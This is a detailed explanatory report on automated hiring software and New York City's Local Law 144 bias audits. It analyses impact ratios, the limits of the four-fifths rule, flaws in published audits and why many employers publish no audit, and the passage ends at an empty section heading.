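# Automated Hiring Systems: What Bias Audits, Regulators and Lawsuits Have Caught and Missed

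## How automated hiring tools are used, and who can check them

Automated hiring systems are software that employers use to score, rank, interview and reject job applicants. They range from simple filters that search résumés for keywords to machine-learning models that predict how well a person will do in a job. Employers often buy this software from a vendor, the company that makes or sells it. The employer or employment agency that uses it on applicants is the deployer. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), the city's legal term for software whose score, ranking or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion.

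Estimates of how common the tools are depend on which uses are counted. The most useful recent figure comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026* by SHRM (2026), a professional association for human resources (HR) staff. Its December 2025 survey of 1,908 HR professionals (the methods note gives 1,722) found that 27% of their organisations used AI in recruiting. This figure is approximate because the respondents came from SHRM's own panel and the results are unweighted. The share of applicants who encounter such a tool is probably higher, because the largest employers are the most likely to use AI in HR and also receive many applications. Hirevue's *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 77% of HR teams using AI weekly or daily, but Hirevue sells hiring software, and its figure includes minor uses such as drafting a job description.

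### One application, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a customer service job at a large company. She uploads a résumé, and parsing software extracts her past employers, dates, degrees and skills into separate fields. The software's vendor has decided which fields exist and how the software handles an unusual layout or a gap between jobs. The employer has decided what else the form asks and which answers are compulsory. The original file and the extracted record usually both go into the employer's applicant tracking system, the database in which recruiters follow each candidate. If the parser misses one of her jobs, every later step works from a record without that job, and she will probably never see the record.

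Next the software compares her record with the vacancy and produces a match score. The simplest version is a scanner that gives priority to résumés with certain keywords. *Select Issues*, issued in May 2023 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US law against discrimination at work, includes this scanner in a list of hiring tools. More complex versions learn from historical data. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024), by Raghavan and Kim, describes how such a model breaks an applicant's material into discrete data points and derives a recommendation from them. The vendor controls what the score measures and, in most cases, which data the model learnt from. The deployer supplies the job description, sometimes chooses how much weight particular skills get, and sets the cut-off, the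 score below which an application goes no further. The system stores the score but may not store the version of the model that produced it, and without that version nobody can reliably reproduce the score later.

If she clears the cut-off, a chatbot may ask her about shifts, licences or experience and reject her immediately if an answer fails a requirement the employer set in advance. She may instead have to record video answers to set questions. The EEOC's 2023 list included video software that evaluated candidates on their facial expressions and speech patterns, as well as games and tests that gave people a "job fit" score for personality or aptitude. The deployer usually picks the questions and the disqualifying answers, while the vendor controls how the software transcribes and scores what she says. This step tends to produce the most sensitive data in the process: chat logs, transcripts,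 and recordings of her face and voice, often stored on the vendor's servers.

The recruiter then sees the remaining candidates listed by score. The vendor's software sets the order, and the deployer decides how far down the list anyone reads and whether a recruiter may overrule it. If the recruiter opens only the first 40 applications, a candidate in 300th place is in effect rejected, even though she passed every cut-off. Ranking also relies more heavily on the score than screening does, because differences too small to matter at a threshold can decide whose application is read. Under the federal guidelines on hiring tests, which the EEOC (1978) and three other agencies issued, evidence that justifies using a test on a pass/fail basis may not be enough to justify ranking people by it. The system keeps the list and, in many products, a log of which applications the recruiter opened.

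The last step is the rejection email. The deployer writes the template and chooses when the vendor's system sends it. The email typically gives no score or reason, and the tracking system keeps a status code and a date. According to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026), AI filtering rejects the vast majority of applications.

Under the 1978 guidelines, US employers should also keep records, available for inspection, of how their selection procedures affect people by sex and by race or ethnic group. An employer with large numbers of applicants may keep a suitable sample. If an employer has kept no such records and a group is under-represented in the job, the agencies may infer a discriminatory effect.

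In its 2023 guidance, which never had the force of law, the EEOC took the view that an employer may be liable for a discriminatory tool that an outside vendor designed, even if the vendor had assessed the tool and wrongly reported no problem. The employer can see the outcomes for its own vacancies, and the vendor knows the model and may see outcomes across many customers. Checking whether the tool puts women or any other group at a disadvantage requires combined outcomes for many applicants, which a rejected applicant does not have because she knows only about her own rejection.

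### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral, whether or not anyone intended it. The main US law against it is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Raghavan and Kim describe the three steps of a disparate impact lawsuit under Title VII. First, the plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a group. This is the only step that a bias audit's calculations address. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defence succeeds, the plaintiff may still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

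A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. For tools that score applicants without selecting any, New York's audits replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group's applicants who score above the median of the whole sample.

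The four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8. If only 39 of them had advanced, it would have been 0.78 and the rule would have flagged the tool.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and has never been the legal test. The 1978 guidelines offered it to help federal agencies decide where to look, and they list exceptions in the same paragraph. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact (the guidelines' term for disparate impact) if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has made the applicant pool unusual. Courts have mostly avoided relying on the rule. Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that a plaintiff can prove disparate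 impact with a ratio above 0.8 and fail with one below it.

One reason is that the ratio ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms, one with a hundred applicants of each sex and the other with ten. Each hires 30% of the men and 20% of the women, for a ratio of 0.67. At the small firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would have made men the disadvantaged group. The opposite error, passing a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance, is easier to overlook. In the earlier example of 50 men and 40 women, a chi-squared test, one of the standard tests that courts have used, gives a probability of about 16% that chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide. If every number were ten times larger, the ratio would still be 0.8, which passes, but the probability would drop below one in 100,000.

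The result also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off and which steps the audit measures. Suppose the employer in the example raises its cut-off, so that only 20 men and 10 women advance. The women's ratio falls to 0.5, although the vendor has not changed the model. Ratios also multiply across steps. If women advance at 90% of the men's rate at the match score, the interview and the ranking, each step passes, but women's overall rate is only 73% of the men's. Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies first examine the total selection process, or "bottom line", and normally examine its components only if the total shows a problem, whereas an audit of a single tool covers just one component.

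An impact ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose at random from a large number of applicants would get a ratio close to 1. The 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule do not apply to discrimination based on age or disability.

The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. By October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review. Rescission would not affect how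 other agencies apply them, according to the EEOC's summary, which the National Law Review quotes. New York City defines the impact ratio in its own rules, so its audits would still use it if the guidelines were rescinded.

### Five kinds of check

Five kinds of checks have found problems in hiring software, or could have. They differ in who starts them, what the checker can see, and what the checker can force a company to do.

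- A mandated audit starts because a law obliges the deployer to have one; the auditor sees the data that the deployer or vendor hands over and can compel nothing, though the law may require the deployer to publish the results.
- A regulator's inspection starts on the agency's initiative or after a complaint, and its reach depends on the statute: some agencies can demand records and impose or seek penalties, while others inspect with the company's consent and make recommendations.
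- A lawsuit starts with an applicant, or an agency acting for applicants, and if it survives the early motions to dismiss it, the plaintiff can obtain internal documents and data under the court's authority, and the court can award damages or order a change of practice.
- A security certification starts with the vendor, which pays an outside assessor to compare its security practices with a standard such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001; the assessor sees the systems that the vendor has put in scope and can withhold a clean report but order nothing.
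- Discovery by an outsider starts with a researcher, a journalist or a curious applicant, who sees only what is reachable from outside the company and has no power over it except publicity.

What an auditor can see and ask depends largely on who hires them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) separates external auditors, whom the organisation under audit hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not. Regulators, journalists and non-profit groups are third parties. The independent auditor under New York's law is external, and so is the assessor behind a security certificate. Both get access to the company, but only on terms it has agreed to by contract. Outside researchers can ask any question, but they usually have very little information with which to answer it.

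Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, meaning the auditor can choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs but cannot see its inner workings. An auditor with this access could submit two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. Calculating an impact ratio requires less access, because an auditor can do it from a spreadsheet of each applicant's sex, race and outcome without using the tool. Cen and Alur acknowledge that even black-box access cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Answering those questions requires internal documents, which only a regulator with the statutory power or a party to a lawsuit can make a company hand over.

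## What 116 published New York City bias audits showed

### What an auditor must calculate

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the details of a Local Law 144 audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category of applicant, using selection rates if the tool selects or classifies applicants and scoring rates if it scores them. The results fill three tables: one by sex, one by race and ethnicity (seven categories from a federal reporting form), and one for the 14 combinations of sex and race. The tables leave out people whose sex or race is unknown, so the auditor must also state how many of them the tool assessed.

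The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the vendor or the employer or have a financial interest in either. In practice, though, one of them pays for the audit. An employer must not use a tool whose latest audit is more than a year old. It must also post a summary in the employment section of its website, giving the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, and the date it began using the tool.

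Local Law 144 doesn't require audits to cover age, disability or pregnancy, and nearly all the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected kept to the required categories. Nobody has to test whether people with high scores are better at the job, or whether the vendor keeps applicants' data secure. The rule also sets no pass mark and doesn't require anyone to act on a bad result. In one of the city's worked examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women get an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with those figures could publish them and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

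### How many audits contained a low ratio

The city does not appear to keep a public list of the audits, so Gerchick and colleagues had to look for them one website at a time. Starting in July 2023, six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, then auditors' websites, where finding one audit often led to several more. They copied the results from PDFs, slide presentations and web pages into a single dataset and checked every entry by hand against the original. They left out one report that disappeared from its website before they had saved a copy.

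By early November 2024, the researchers had collected 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Eleven auditors produced the reports, which covered tools from 22 vendors. A report often contained several audits, because the researchers counted the results for each tool and each position separately, for a total of 116. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has argued for stricter audits, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the figures.

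In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. When each audit's ratios are grouped into sets by type of category, such as race, 23% of the sets had a ratio that low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The other 59% had no clear pattern.

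These figures look much worse than an earlier count. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues examined the 13 unique reports they could find by November 2023. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports, or about 2%, were below 0.8. The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which does not quite match that count, and Gerchick and colleagues repeat the 96% figure. The later sample is much larger and covers another year, which may explain some of the difference.

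But whether one counts ratios or audits probably matters more. A complete audit has 23 ratios, and 20 of them can fall below 0.8, since the best group in each of the three tables has a ratio of 1 by definition. If each of the 20 had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one such ratio (1 − 0.96²⁰). This calculation is rough, because real ratios are not independent and many audits omit some of them, but it shows that 96% of ratios could be above 0.8 while more than half of the audits contained one below it.

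Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools discriminate. With 20 comparisons, some on very small groups, a fair tool will sometimes produce a low ratio by chance. In another of the city's worked examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance and their ratio is 0.79, but it would be 0.90 if one more advanced. The published audits are also a selected sample, which probably makes the tools look better than they are. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

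The city tried to deal with small groups by letting auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give the category's size and rate. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of impact ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. A percentage is an odd way to guard against small numbers. The category of four people in the "culture fit" example is above 2% and must be included, but an auditor could leave out a category of 200,000 in a dataset of 15 million applications.

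### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex was unknown. In several, these applicants far outnumbered the ones in the tables. To see how much this could change the results, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest value that each impact ratio could take.

Let x be the number of applicants of unknown group. The method places all x of them in one group, and supposes either that the tool rejected every one or that it selected every one. The group's selection rate must then lie between these two values:

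- lowest: selected ÷ (known applicants + x)
- highest: (selected + x) ÷ (known applicants + x)

Dividing each by the best group's published rate gives the bounds on the impact ratio. Suppose a group has 200 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 100, and another 300 applicants are of unknown group. The lowest possible rate is 100/500 = 0.2 and the highest is 400/500 = 0.8. If the best group's rate is 0.5, the audit would report an impact ratio of 1 for this group, but the ratio could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6. (At 1.6 the group would have overtaken the best group, whose rate the method holds fixed.)

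By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This result is extreme because the method assumes, for each group in turn, that every applicant of unknown group belonged to that group and that the tool rejected all of them, although the same people cannot belong to two groups at once. Gerchick and colleagues say this assumption is unlikely to hold in practice. They chose it partly because it was the least restrictive one they considered.

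They also tried assuming that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, and the share fell to 28%. In the example, if the group made up a fifth of known applicants, 60 of the 300 unknown applicants would be assigned to it, and its bounds would narrow to 0.77 and 1.23. This is still not a middle estimate, because the lower bound assumes that the tool rejected all 60.

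Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish what happened to the 300 people, which the vendor usually knows even if nobody knows their race. This would narrow the range considerably without anyone being asked for their race. If the tool had selected 150 of the 300, the worst case for the group would be that all 150 rejected applicants belonged to it and none of the selected ones did. Its rate would then be 100/350 and its ratio 0.57. In the best case the ratio would be 1.43, so the range would still be wide.

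### Pooled, invented and repeated data

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, which under the city's rule means data from real use of the tool. The rule allows an auditor to pool this data from many employers. An employer can then rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. This lets vendors commission one audit for all their customers, but pooling can hide disparities at individual employers. Suppose two employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. One advances 60 men and 30 women, and the other advances 30 men and 60 women. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1.

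Readers often cannot tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. The trading firm Jump Trading, for example, has posted BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), which covers a model by the vendor Eightfold that scores how well an applicant's skills and experience fit a job. The figures come from about 75 million applications, and the tables do not separate out Jump Trading's applicants. Users of the model can also calibrate the job requirements, which may change the scores, but Eightfold did the testing itself and used no such calibration.

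Another 16% of reports used test data, meaning anything other than historical data, and for the remaining 9% Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind was used. The rule permits test data when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. In some audits, such as a 2024 audit for a company called Landed, the applicants' scores came from random.uniform, a Python function that picks a random number from a given range. These scores are unrelated to what the tool would give a real applicant, and in a large sample they produce ratios close to 1 however biased the tool is. In another audit, of an image analysis system, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

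The researchers also found identical results in audits that appeared to be separate, which they call silent duplicates. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted audits of tools by HireVue, a vendor of video interviews and assessments, and some of the results were the same down to the number of applicants. DCI Consulting Group had done all of the audits. Pooled data is a plausible explanation, and pooling is legal. But an applicant who compared these employers could easily mistake one analysis for several.

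More than half of the audits (54%) contained an impact ratio above 1, which the definition does not allow because the reference is supposed to be the group with the highest rate. Most of these were again DCI's audits of HireVue tools, where the way DCI combined the data sometimes made another group the reference. In one other audit, the reference seems to have been the group with the highest rate among those above the 2% threshold. Using a reference group with a lower rate raises every other group's ratio. For example, if the highest selection rate is 60%, a group at 45% has a ratio of 0.75, but against a reference group at 50%, its ratio is 0.9.

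For two tools from the vendor HackerRank, one of them a plagiarism detector, a higher impact ratio means a worse outcome. The plagiarism detector "selects" people by flagging them, so the group it flags most often gets a ratio of 1. Gerchick and colleagues excluded both tools from their analysis of impact ratios.

Basic facts were often missing too. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the rule requires it. In 62%, they could not tell which job the tool was for, which the rule does not require audits to state. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these seemed to use data from the same period as before. The reports did not identify the version of the tool, so a change in the ratios from one year to the next could mean that the vendor had changed the model or just that different people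 had applied.

### Why the median test can miss bias

For tools that give scores, the audit has another weakness that better data would not fix. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a different cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 0.5, so the audit correctly gives an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

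The city first proposed comparing groups' average scores, then switched to the median. Before the law took effect, *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argued that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because each reduces a whole distribution of scores to a single point. Filippi, Zannone and their colleagues work for Holistic AI, which later became one of the two most common auditors in the Gerchick dataset.

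In the simplest example, two groups both have normally distributed scores with an average of 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. The averages and the medians are equal, so both tests give a ratio of 1. If the standard deviations are 8 and 12 and the employer sets its cut-off at 65, about 3% of the narrower group and 11% of the wider group pass, for a ratio of 0.29. If the cut-off is low instead, a larger share of the wider group fails.

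Filippi and colleagues then examined real data from ten models that a recruitment company had trained, with scores for 77,460 candidates. The company's cut-off was 50 out of 100. Testing each model for sex and for ethnicity gave 20 cases. In three of them, some group's ratio was below 0.8 at the company's cut-off, but the median test found nothing. The researchers had not expected much difference, because 50 is the middle of the range and would also be the median if scores were symmetrical. Employers who interview only the top few per cent use cut-offs much further from the median, so the test may well do worse for them.

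The paper proposes two replacements. One is a group's average impact ratio over every possible cut-off, from selecting everybody to selecting nobody. The other is the proportion of those cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both can give extra weight to the cut-offs employers are likely to use. They seem most useful for a vendor's audit, because customers choose different cut-offs. For a single employer that knows its cut-off, calculating the ratio at that point would be simpler.

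### How auditors defend the audits

Auditors have been among the law's more detailed critics, but they also defend it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) call the law an important step towards standard, independent AI audits. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for complying with the law. They say they understand why the city chose the impact ratio, because it can be calculated for a tool in use without knowing which applicants would have done the job well. More ambitious measures of fairness often need that information, which employers don't have for the people they rejected.

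A different defence is that a good auditor does more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes the method of BABL AI, the firm that carried out the Eightfold audit. In this "criterion audit", modelled on the auditing of company accounts, the auditor checks the system against published criteria and gives a pass or fail opinion. For Local Law 144, the criteria cover disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. The disparate impact criteria cover the city's calculations and require the company to justify its choices of data and measure. The governance criteria require a named person or committee to be responsible for the risk of bias and to have done that work. The risk assessment criteria require the company to have identified and evaluated how its tool could be biased.

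Lam and colleagues argue that the extra parts make the calculations more reliable. For example, if an auditor learns from the risk assessment that recruiters see candidates a page at a time and mostly contact those on the first page, the auditor can check whether the measure in the disparate impact analysis accounts for this. This resembles the problem with the median, and an auditor who only filled in the city's tables would have no reason to consider it. However, the published tables in BABL AI's 2025 audit use only the median, even though, according to the report, employers may use Eightfold's scores to rank applicants.

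In this version of the method, the company tests its own tool and the auditor checks the evidence by reading documents, interviewing staff and watching some of the calculations. Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping. They prefer verification because it is cheaper on a large scale and because auditors may not judge the quality of their own tests impartially. This argument has some merit, but verification leaves the auditor dependent on the audited company's data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say the companies they see are committed to compliance, but they still want regulators to fully evaluate a small random share of audited systems, so that dishonest reporting becomes risky.

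A pass is the auditor's opinion of the company's testing and how the company presented the results. Under BABL AI's criteria, a tool with a ratio below 0.8 can still pass if the company can offer a justification based on the ratio's possible causes. The same report states that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free". Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor had passed tools in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, citing the 2023 and 2024 audits of Eightfold's model. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any part.

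### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the Gerchick count for audits published since November 2024. The New York State Comptroller's Office examined 32 companies with published audits as part of a wider review of how the city enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the office identified 17 potential violations, including problems with audit quality, data and methods, and auditor independence. They write for DCI, which audited the HireVue tools. Individual recent audits suggest that the old problems remain.

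The largest audit is probably that of Eightfold's model. Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026) presents the 2026 version, which BABL AI also conducted. The model passed every part, and its lowest impact ratio was 0.88. The sex table covers 23.8 million applications and leaves out 75.0 million. The race table covers 15.5 million and leaves out 85.6 million, or 85% of the total, up from 79% the year before. With so much missing, the Gerchick bounds are almost useless, running from about 0.06 to 1.46 for white applicants. The published rates are very precise because they cover millions of applicants, but they may not hold for the rest, since people who state their race may differ from people who do not.

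The 2026 audit also departs from the city's definition of a scoring rate. The rule counts applicants who score above the median, and Eightfold reports those who score at or above it. The difference could matter because Eightfold's scores go from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, so many applicants may score exactly the median. Suppose the median is 3.5. In one group, 40% of applicants score higher and 30% score exactly 3.5. In another group of the same size, 20% score higher and 50% score exactly 3.5. If ties count, both groups have a scoring rate of 70% and the ratio is 1. Under the city's definition, the rates are 40% and 20%, and the ratio is 0.5. The published tables do not give the number of ties, so readers cannot tell whether the choice made any difference.

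The 2025 version contains two numerical errors. BABL AI gives scoring rates of 0.599 for men and 0.624 for women, which makes the men's ratio 0.960, but the table lists 0.932. The report also lists 50.9 million applications with unknown sex or unknown race, which is impossible if 60.3 million had unknown race, as it lists elsewhere. Neither error brings any ratio near 0.8. But the audit criteria required accurate impact ratio calculations, and the auditor passed that section. Gerchick and colleagues had found similar errors in the earlier audits, including selection rates that did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

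PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) is a more informative recent example because it uses data from the accounting firm's own applicants, from June 2025 to April 2026. Among Asian applicants, 70.3% passed, compared with 86.2% of white applicants. PwC reports an impact ratio of 0.81, just above four-fifths. The audit included more than 41,000 Asian applicants, half of all applicants whose race was known, and chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large among so many people. If Asian applicants had passed at the same rate as white applicants, about 6,600 more would have passed. The gap may have a lawful explanation, such as differences in qualifications, but the audit does not test for one.

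Even PwC's audit has gaps. PwC does not name the tool or the auditor, and it mentions applications with unknown categories without saying how many there were. Because PwC had not yet started using the tool when the audit took place, its past applications count as test data under the city's definitions, although PwC calls them historic. This kind of test data is far better than random numbers, because real people had applied to the same firm. PwC also reserves the right to argue that the law does not apply to the tool.

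### Proposals for reform

The easiest reforms concern publication. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit each audit to the enforcement agency, which would post it in a central collection, and that old audits stay online. Some employers and auditors now overwrite the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers also recommend publishing audits in a machine-readable format, with the tool's version number, the date it was first used and the period the data covers. They would require employers to register an audit as a condition of using the tool. These changes would have saved the researchers most of their hundreds of hours and would make missing information and duplicates much easier to spot, though they would not improve any individual audit.

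Deciding which data audits should use is harder. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want audits to use only the last 12 months of data, and only from hiring relevant to New York. They would also abolish the 2% exclusion, because it can leave out the groups most at risk. Each proposal makes sense, but together they would produce small samples and more ratios like the one for the 17 Native American women. Auditors would then need to publish a margin of error or a significance test with each ratio, as BABL AI's criteria already require for selection rates. Gerchick and colleagues would keep pooled data but require auditors to explain how they combined it and to measure disparities across the full range of scores. They also want audits to cover more groups, such as older and disabled applicants, and auditors to get more access to the tool itself where feasible.

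*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) goes further and proposes auditing individual decisions. Its program replaces an applicant's protected characteristics, and features closely linked to them, with those of the advantaged group, then runs the hiring tool again. If the decision changes, the program flags it for human review. The program was tested on US census records, with high income standing in for being hired. Reviewing the first 5% of decisions in the program's ranking found 55% of the people whom those features had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose by group membership.

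This would give a rejected applicant evidence about her own case, which no impact ratio can do. The results are less impressive than they sound, though, because Barach defines a harmed person by the same re-scoring that the program uses to find one. The program can also miss bias that works through features nobody has listed as suspect. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to the legal benchmark, because apparently neutral qualifications were still correlated with the protected characteristics.

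## Employers that published no audit, and the agency meant to find them

Gerchick and colleagues found audits from only 31 organisations, in a city with many thousands of employers. Perhaps few employers use a tool that Local Law 144 covers, or many do and have not published an audit. Wright and colleagues investigated this in *Null Compliance* and concluded that nobody outside the companies can tell which is true.

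### 391 employers, 18 audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students on a Cornell University course searched for audits as a job applicant might. After an hour's training, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They also looked for the notice that employers must give applicants before using a tool on them. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask for corrections, which produced two more audits. Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Some employers may have emailed the notice to people after they applied, but the students did not submit applications and so could not see it.

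Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, instead reports 14 audits and 12 notices among 267 employers in its summary, *New Research*. Both counts are correct, because the 267 are only those employers in the sample that had a job open in New York City when a student looked.

| Employers | Number | Audits | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
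| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The 267 are the fairer group to judge, because the law applies only to jobs in the city. But even 5% is probably too high for employers in general. The researchers drew their sample of 391 at random from a list of 511 employers that included those from their pilot study, which had already found 14 employers with audits. If all 14 were on the list, about 11 would have been in the sample (14 × 391/511), so only about seven of the 18 audits came from other employers. Most employers on the list were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the study is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

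Some audits may also have been online but never found. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Fewer than a third of the documents they recorded as possible audits were audits, because large employers also publish privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits that look similar. Experienced searchers had trouble too. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* finding five companies' results with tips from lawyers and auditors, while the pilot study had found 14 employers' reports a month earlier.

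### When a tool "substantially assists" a decision

Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and so falls under Local Law 144, in three situations:

- the employer relies on the tool's output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision.

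Whether the law applies therefore depends on both what the software does and how the employer uses it. Suppose a bank and a retailer buy the same product. The bank gives the match score half the weight in its hiring decisions and splits the rest between an interview and a work sample, so the law covers its tool. The retailer weights all three equally. Because the score counts no more than the other two, the retailer's tool is probably exempt. But the score could still determine whom the retailer hires. If its interviewers give nearly everyone four out of five, and the work sample scores vary just as little, the candidates' totals will differ almost entirely because of the match score.

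Human involvement does not by itself take a tool outside the law, though many people believe it does. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* quotes Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who covers hiring software, describing human involvement as a loophole that many employers use. If software rejects everyone below a cut-off before a recruiter looks at the applications, the employer has arguably relied on the output alone for those people, even if a person chooses among the rest. Wright and colleagues found several employers telling applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough for an exemption. But each employer decides for itself whether it is exempt, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that decision.

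Wright and colleagues call the result null compliance, meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, only some of which are breaches. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit done and decided not to publish it, may have notified applicants privately, or may have put the documents somewhere the students did not look.

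Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said Local Law 144 did not apply to them, which the researchers had no way to check. One company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. The law had changed how that company hired, but a student searching its website would have recorded a missing audit.

Published audits do not show how many employers the law covers either, because a cautious company may publish one when it has no duty to. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not an AEDT. Researchers therefore don't know how many employers had to publish an audit, even among those that did.

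Wright and colleagues would remove most of this discretion by extending the law to any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer uses it. The bank and the retailer would then both need an audit. Employers that give the score hardly any weight would also have to pay for an audit or stop using the tool. But an investigator could establish whether the law applied by looking at the software, without reconstructing how each recruiter weighed the evidence.

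### Why a lawyer might advise against publishing

Fines under Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation. An employer fined the maximum every day for a year would pay $547,500, which Wright and colleagues treat as the theoretical limit. They say the law is unclear on whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. If it meant one applicant, an employer that screened 10,000 people could owe up to $15 million.

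The risks of publishing are harder to estimate. An impact ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer begin a disparate impact case, and even a higher ratio could be of some use. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish because a city law requires it. An employer's lawyer might therefore prefer a small chance of a city fine to a larger chance of an expensive lawsuit, and advise keeping the audit private. The employer would be breaking Local Law 144 if the law covered its tool, but an outsider would know only that it hadn't published an audit.

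Wright and colleagues present this as speculation, with some evidence. They point to the clients who paid for audits and never posted them, and to auditors' statements that many, and possibly most, tools on the market fall below four-fifths. Very few of the published ratios were that low, though a count of ratios cannot be compared directly with a count of tools. One employer had also taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the study began. It did not reply when the researchers asked about the report, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

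Fear of lawsuits does not stop every employer from publishing an unfavorable audit. Many of the posted audits that Gerchick and colleagues later collected contained low ratios. A plaintiff may also obtain an unpublished audit during a lawsuit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege to find and fix gaps. Privilege generally protects a lawyer's advice from disclosure to an opponent, so the public may never see the most candid assessment of an audit.

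### How the definition stayed narrow

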